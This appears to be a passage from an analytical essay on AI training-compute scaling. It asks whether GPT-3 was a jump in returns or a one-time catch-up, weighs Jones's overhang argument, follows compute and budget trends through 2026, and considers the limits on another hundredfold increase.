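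The difference came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI trained o1 further to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Sinha and colleagues found a similar difference between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of their adding task, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100. Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

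Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. The essay quotes a view that perplexity is much better than counting compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects these gains, unlike a count of operations.

Kaplan's example is a serious problem for perplexity as a measure of models in 2026, but it matters less for GPT-3. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 and GPT-3 only to predict text, so no later stage of training could have raised GPT-3's abilities without lowering its loss. The prompt could still make a large difference. With the same parameters, GPT-3 got 34 percent of three-digit additions right without examples in the prompt and 80 percent with them. Some of the abilities that astonished people in 2020 may therefore have depended partly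 on people learning how to prompt the model.

### What would count as a jump in returns for an ability

To show that returns jumped for some ability, a researcher would need models trained with the same recipe at many closely spaced amounts of compute. Most of the improvement would have to come from a small increase in compute, such as a doubling, after earlier doublings had brought little. The jump should also remain when nearly correct answers get partial credit and when the models are retrained from different random starting values.

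Two-digit addition comes closest to meeting this standard. The score rose by 44 points as the model grew from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, a much faster rise than at smaller sizes. But the 13-billion-parameter model took less compute to train than Google had used for T5-11B the year before. If returns to compute jumped for simple addition, they jumped at a scale the field had already reached, not because GPT-3 was so large.

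The evidence on three-digit arithmetic has a gap where it matters most, between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Training a 50-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's recipe would have taken less than a third of GPT-3's compute. If that model scored around 40 percent on three-digit addition, a large step along an ordinary S-shaped curve would explain GPT-3's result. If it still scored about 10 percent, the curve must have become much steeper above that size, and the case for a jump in returns would be stronger, at least for this ability.

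## Why the money was spent, and whether the step was a one-time catch-up

OpenAI spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 as it had on GPT-2. Later events show which of three patterns this increase fits.

In a one-time step, a developer spends far more than before, and growth then resumes at its old rate from the higher level. In a lasting rise in the growth rate, many more large increases follow the first, and later models move further and further above the old trend. In a catch-up, a lagging field grows faster than the frontier until it catches up, then slows to the frontier's rate.

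The patterns lead to very different forecasts for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, 2.8 years after GPT-3:

| Pattern | Growth after GPT-3 | Compute expected in March 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise, at the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 53-fold a year | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| One-time step, then the usual growth of language models | 9.5-fold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Catch-up, then the growth of the AI frontier since 2018 | 4.2-fold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

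If GPT-3 was a one-time step for AI as a whole, and not just for language models, growth afterwards would look the same as after a catch-up, but the record would be above the frontier's old trend line instead of on it.

### The overhang argument

Two months after GPT-3 came out, Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, argued that much larger models would follow almost at once. Jones used "overhang" for a situation in which people have long been able to build a very powerful AI system but haven't, because nobody realised it was possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

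1. GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour.
2. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could pay $1 billion or more for a model 100 times larger.
3. GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, so executives could start to treat language models as a business.
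4. No other obstacle was likely to prevent such a project.
5. GPT-3 would therefore trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, within months.

Jones took the fourth premise seriously and considered each obstacle. OpenAI's scaling laws were expected to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. He thought this prediction might result from the short texts used in the analysis. The concern proved unfounded, because GPT-4 later used about 24 times those 10,000 petaflop/s-days and was far more capable than GPT-3.

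He was also not very worried about running out of text. He estimated that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens, and that the world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. (By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need about 32 trillion.)

The supply of chips was a bigger problem than Jones allowed for in his conclusion. He calculated that GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, which would occupy $5 million worth of V100s for a year, and that $5 million was about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. On these numbers, one project 100 times larger would have needed a quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to start one. Jones acknowledged that this could exhaust the supply and that Nvidia would find it hard to raise production within months.

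Jones also thought that compute could become more than ten times cheaper. The $5 million estimate implies about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, while a $1,000 gaming card running at its peak speed for a year would provide the same compute for $25. But chips in a large cluster don't run at their peak. GPT-3's V100s seem to have reached 20 percent of theirs, and at that rate the gaming cards would cost about $125 per petaflop/s-day, before servers and networking. Jones suspected that the $25 figure left something out, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

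The projects did not appear. Google published a model with many times GPT-3's parameters in January 2021, but it was sparse and used nowhere near 100 times the compute. Nine months after his post, Jones called it "shrill" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed other people had changed their minds about as much as he had, but his own reaction to GPT-3 was extreme. He had dropped everything to move into AI safety. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than he expected.

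A hundredfold increase over GPT-3 took until December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Jones was right that large companies could pay for much larger models, but wrong about how soon they would decide to build them and be able to get the chips.

### Why other companies did not follow

A reader of Jones's post asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such a model in private. Gwern answered that the people in charge there didn't believe simple networks would become broadly capable if made large enough. In his account, Google's own AI group was too practical to bet on the idea, while DeepMind expected to build general intelligence from many parts, inventing and tuning each one separately. DeepMind used large amounts of compute only after it had found a design that clearly benefited from it, as with AlphaStar.

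OpenAI had far fewer staff than DeepMind and no parent company to fund it. Gwern compared its strategy to a start-up's bet on a truth that others have missed. If the bet failed, OpenAI would have lost little, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

Gwern later explained why nobody made the next hundredfold step. GPT-3 had reached the limit of what an ordinary industrial research budget could pay for. Going much further needed a different kind of budget, though still a small one compared with what companies lose on a failed drug or governments spend on a particle collider. He thought that no company with that much money believed in scaling strongly enough to commit it, and that OpenAI had become busy selling software. He distinguished this budget overhang from other kinds, such as the one that falling chip prices create, which keep growing.

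The number of chips used in later training runs supports him. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 4,480 GPUs, and Google trained PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, on 6,144 TPUs. Both figures are well below the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-3, so for almost two years the largest runs grew through faster chips, better use of them and longer training. If companies had been eager to scale, they could at least have matched OpenAI's cluster.

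But Google had trained Meena with over a third of GPT-3's compute four months before GPT-3, so it was willing to spend. If Gwern is right, it lacked a plan to keep multiplying the compute. The delay may also be partly due to the time it took to build a cluster much larger than OpenAI's, and one forum user suggested that the pandemic slowed everyone down.

Beliefs at Google did change. When asked again two years later, Gwern said that both DeepMind and Google's own group had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020.

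### Training runs after GPT-3

These are Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest training runs since GPT-3, with the average yearly growth from GPT-3 to each:

| Model | Developer | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Chips | Growth since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | 10,000 | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.8 | 4,480 | 2.1-fold a year |
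| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 6,144 | 3.1-fold |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 | 25,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | 57,000 | 4.2-fold |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 | 80,000 | 4.4-fold |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 200,000 | 4.2-fold |

Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and used slightly under three times the compute. (A calculation from the chip speeds that Nvidia published gives 3.7 times. The difference is close to a third, which is about what it would be if Nvidia's speeds include arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory.)

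If the rise had lasted and OpenAI had kept up its pace from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-4 would have used about a thousand times more compute than it did. A one-time step followed by the usual growth of language models also overestimates GPT-4's compute, by a factor of eight. Even at 7.4-fold a year, the lowest growth rate Epoch AI considers plausible for language models, the estimate is four times too high.

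A one-time catch-up comes closest to explaining the step. Epoch AI extrapolated training compute from GPT-3 at fourfold growth a year and got about 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 (1.5 × 10²⁵ without rounding), compared with its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The same extrapolation gives 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra.

Epoch AI estimated the fourfold rate partly from these same models, so this is not quite a fair test of foresight. A forecaster in June 2020 would have seen compute growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold a year at the frontier. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. GPT-4's compute falls within this range, so the forecaster could have predicted it to within a factor of about three.

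Growth did pause after GPT-3. Compared with a line that starts at GPT-3 and rises 4.2-fold a year, Megatron-Turing NLG came eight months late and PaLM five months late, while GPT-4 came about two months early. We would expect such a pause if GPT-3 came a little early, and this fits the earlier finding that GPT-3 was a few months ahead of the trend from Meena. So there may have been a small one-time step on top of the catch-up.

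OpenAI's other work also supports the view that GPT-3 was a catch-up. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI Five, the video game system the company described in December 2019, took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 35 times as much as GPT-2 used, and GPT-3 used less than five times as much as OpenAI Five. In proportional terms, most of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore brought OpenAI's language models up to the scale it was already using for a video game. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of OpenAI's largest models of all kinds grew about fivefold a year from 2017 to 2024, the same rate it found for Google DeepMind.

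It is less clear why the frontier itself slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that AI as a whole had an overhang before then, because experiments were small compared with the compute available. Researchers could keep scaling up to about 10²² FLOP, but beyond that they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. If it is correct, GPT-2 was still below that limit and GPT-3 was well above it, which would explain why OpenAI needed Microsoft.

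### Investment as a response to expected returns

OpenAI chose to spend so much on compute because its researchers expected the loss to keep falling, and their scaling laws predicted by how much. On this view, the jump in inputs was partly the effect of a discovery about returns, and counting it only as a jump in inputs is misleading. The formula P = f(C, A) leaves out this link because it treats compute as something a developer chooses freely.

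A simple calculation shows how much such a discovery could change spending. Suppose every 1 percent reduction in loss is worth the same amount of money to a company, and call the value of a 100 percent reduction at that rate *v*. With an exponent of *a*, raising compute by 1 percent lowers the loss by *a* percent, which is worth *v* × *a* ÷ 100. It costs 1 percent of what the company already spends. The company should keep adding compute until the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

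spending = *v* × *a*

If a company expected the curve to flatten, with an exponent of 0.025, and then learned that the exponent was 0.05, it would double its spending. OpenAI's spending rose by a factor of about 110. Under these assumptions, the scaling law can explain a factor of two, and the remaining factor of about 55 has to come from *v* or from access to money OpenAI didn't have before.

The example's assumptions are crude. If a model becomes valuable only once it is good enough to sell, a small change in the expected loss can make a pointless project profitable, and spending could then rise much more than twofold. OpenAI also probably hadn't calculated an ideal budget for GPT-2. But the example still makes it doubtful that learning the exponent was enough alone to cause the increase in spending.

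Microsoft announced its investment six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. OpenAI's staff may have seen early results before then, but the company had also bet on scale in earlier projects, which Gwern describes as a conviction. The scaling laws gave people who already held that conviction a better reason to spend the money.

The natural reply to the objection is that learning about a curve does not change it. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in early 2019 with the same text, network and compute, but without knowing the scaling law, the model would have reached the same loss. Similarly, a company that discovers an oil field and then drills many wells has learned something about its returns, but the oil was already there. This seems to settle whether returns jumped at GPT-3, because the relation between compute and loss stayed the same while OpenAI's knowledge of it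 changed.

The reply leaves out that OpenAI also used the scaling laws to decide how to divide its compute between model size and training text. That division is part of the methods, A, so the discovery changed what OpenAI got for its compute. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed two years later that the division was wrong, so it can hardly have caused a jump in returns.

The objection matters more than the reply for predicting the next jump in inputs. Budgets depend on what people believe about returns, and those beliefs can change suddenly even when returns follow a smooth curve. Jones's forecast failed because he expected the change in beliefs to reach other companies within months.

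Investment also influences methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, for example by paying for more experiments. Compute and METR's measure of task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. In their model, a slowdown in compute therefore also slows progress in methods. The model assumes that AI systems cannot keep speeding up software progress without more compute.

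### Training runs and budgets in 2025 and 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026. It cost around $500 million, over 100 times GPT-3's rental price. The cost of the largest runs rose a hundredfold again after GPT-3, but over five years instead of fifteen months, an average of 2.5-fold a year.

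Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run rose roughly tenfold after GPT-4, which is only about a doubling each year. Leading companies now publish little about their training, so the true record may be higher. One outside guess, based on Anthropic's total chip supply, is that its Claude Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3.

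OpenAI broke its pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute with GPT-5, which very likely used less than GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Another such increase would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

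The reason was a change in returns. In September 2024, developers began using new methods of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Tripling the compute for post-training was now at least as useful as tripling the compute for pretraining, even though pretraining had used about 100 times as much. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

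OpenAI could have used the new methods on a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something soon. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

OpenAI based its training compute on expected returns in both 2020 and 2025. In 2020 its researchers expected larger pretraining runs to produce better models, so they did a larger run. In 2025 a dollar bought more improvement when spent on things other than larger pretraining runs, so OpenAI used less compute for the final training run than before.

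Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon be a large part of the total. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have fitted the forecast. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and reports plans to bring 400,000 online.

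Final training runs have also become a poorer measure of investment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including experiments. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost somewhat less than Grok 4's $500 million, and so less than a tenth of the 2024 total. Cottier and colleagues' estimate implies that GPT-3's final run took nearly half of that project's compute. GPT-5's smaller final run therefore doesn't mean OpenAI was investing less, and Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

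Customers now provide much of the money. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before, and that Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That spending covers the whole company, including running its models for customers. In contrast, OpenAI had to find an investor willing to fund GPT-3 before anyone had paid for a language model of that kind.

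### Faster progress without a jump in training compute

Recent progress at Anthropic offers a contrast with GPT-3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research, drawing on 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

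GPT-3's performance was about as far ahead of its trend as its compute was. At Anthropic, performance moved ahead of its trend but training compute did not, which points to better methods or higher returns.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

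Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and one version of this relation is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers three times as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.8. But there are now more good ideas to test, so each unit of research compute is more useful and the company has a reason to buy more. If the company also triples its compute, progress speeds up threefold, with the extra compute accounting for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting 45 percent of METR's 80 percent leaves AI itself with 44 percent of the acceleration, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

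This is the same problem as with OpenAI's spending in 2020, since an improvement in returns led to an increase in inputs. The important difference is that AI assistance raises what Anthropic gets from each experiment, whereas OpenAI's scaling laws described returns that already existed.

A one-time step and faster growth can also occur together. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI performance since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. The data fit best when models trained to reason had their own trend, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. Language-model compute does not show this kind of lasting acceleration after GPT-3.

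### What limits another hundredfold step

OpenAI could multiply its spending by 100 in 2020 because GPT-2 had cost only about $43,000. A training run that cost 100 times as much as Grok 4 would cost $50 billion, nearly half the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their mid-2026 rates. Better chips would lower this figure, but not by much if the step had to happen within fifteen months.

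The number of chips is an even harder limit. A hundred times the hardware of GPT-6 Astra is 10 million GPUs. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Even if Astra's GPUs were no faster than the older H100s, the run would need 14 such data centres, which would cost about $500 billion.

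Taking chips from other users would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it took over all the rest, its supply would grow only seven- to tenfold. To increase the compute for a single training run a hundredfold, it would also have to move most of its chips from experiments and customers to training.

A slower hundredfold increase is still possible, and how long it takes depends on which growth rate holds:

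| Quantity | Growth | Years for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2020 | 5-fold a year | 2.9 |
| World's total AI computing capacity since 2022 | 3.3-fold a year | 3.9 |
| Training compute if runs stop getting longer | 2.9-fold a year | 4.3 |
| New AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 5.0 |

The figure for total capacity comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the figure for new chips comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips, so the largest run's share of that stock has grown by about half each year. This can continue for a while, because a single run still uses a small part of the total, but eventually the two growth rates have to converge.

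Longer training runs have let developers increase compute without adding as many chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027. A developer gains little from a run so long that better chips and methods arrive before it finishes. Companies could make up for the lost growth by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

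Training text may also run short. By the Chinchilla rule, pretraining with 100 times Grok 4's compute would require about 400 trillion tokens, roughly thirty times Jones's estimate of the number of words in all the world's books. Developers can reuse text, generate new text with other models, or put more of the compute into post-training, which needs practice tasks instead of more text. Epoch AI lists shortages of good text and of such tasks among the reasons training compute might grow more slowly than it expects.
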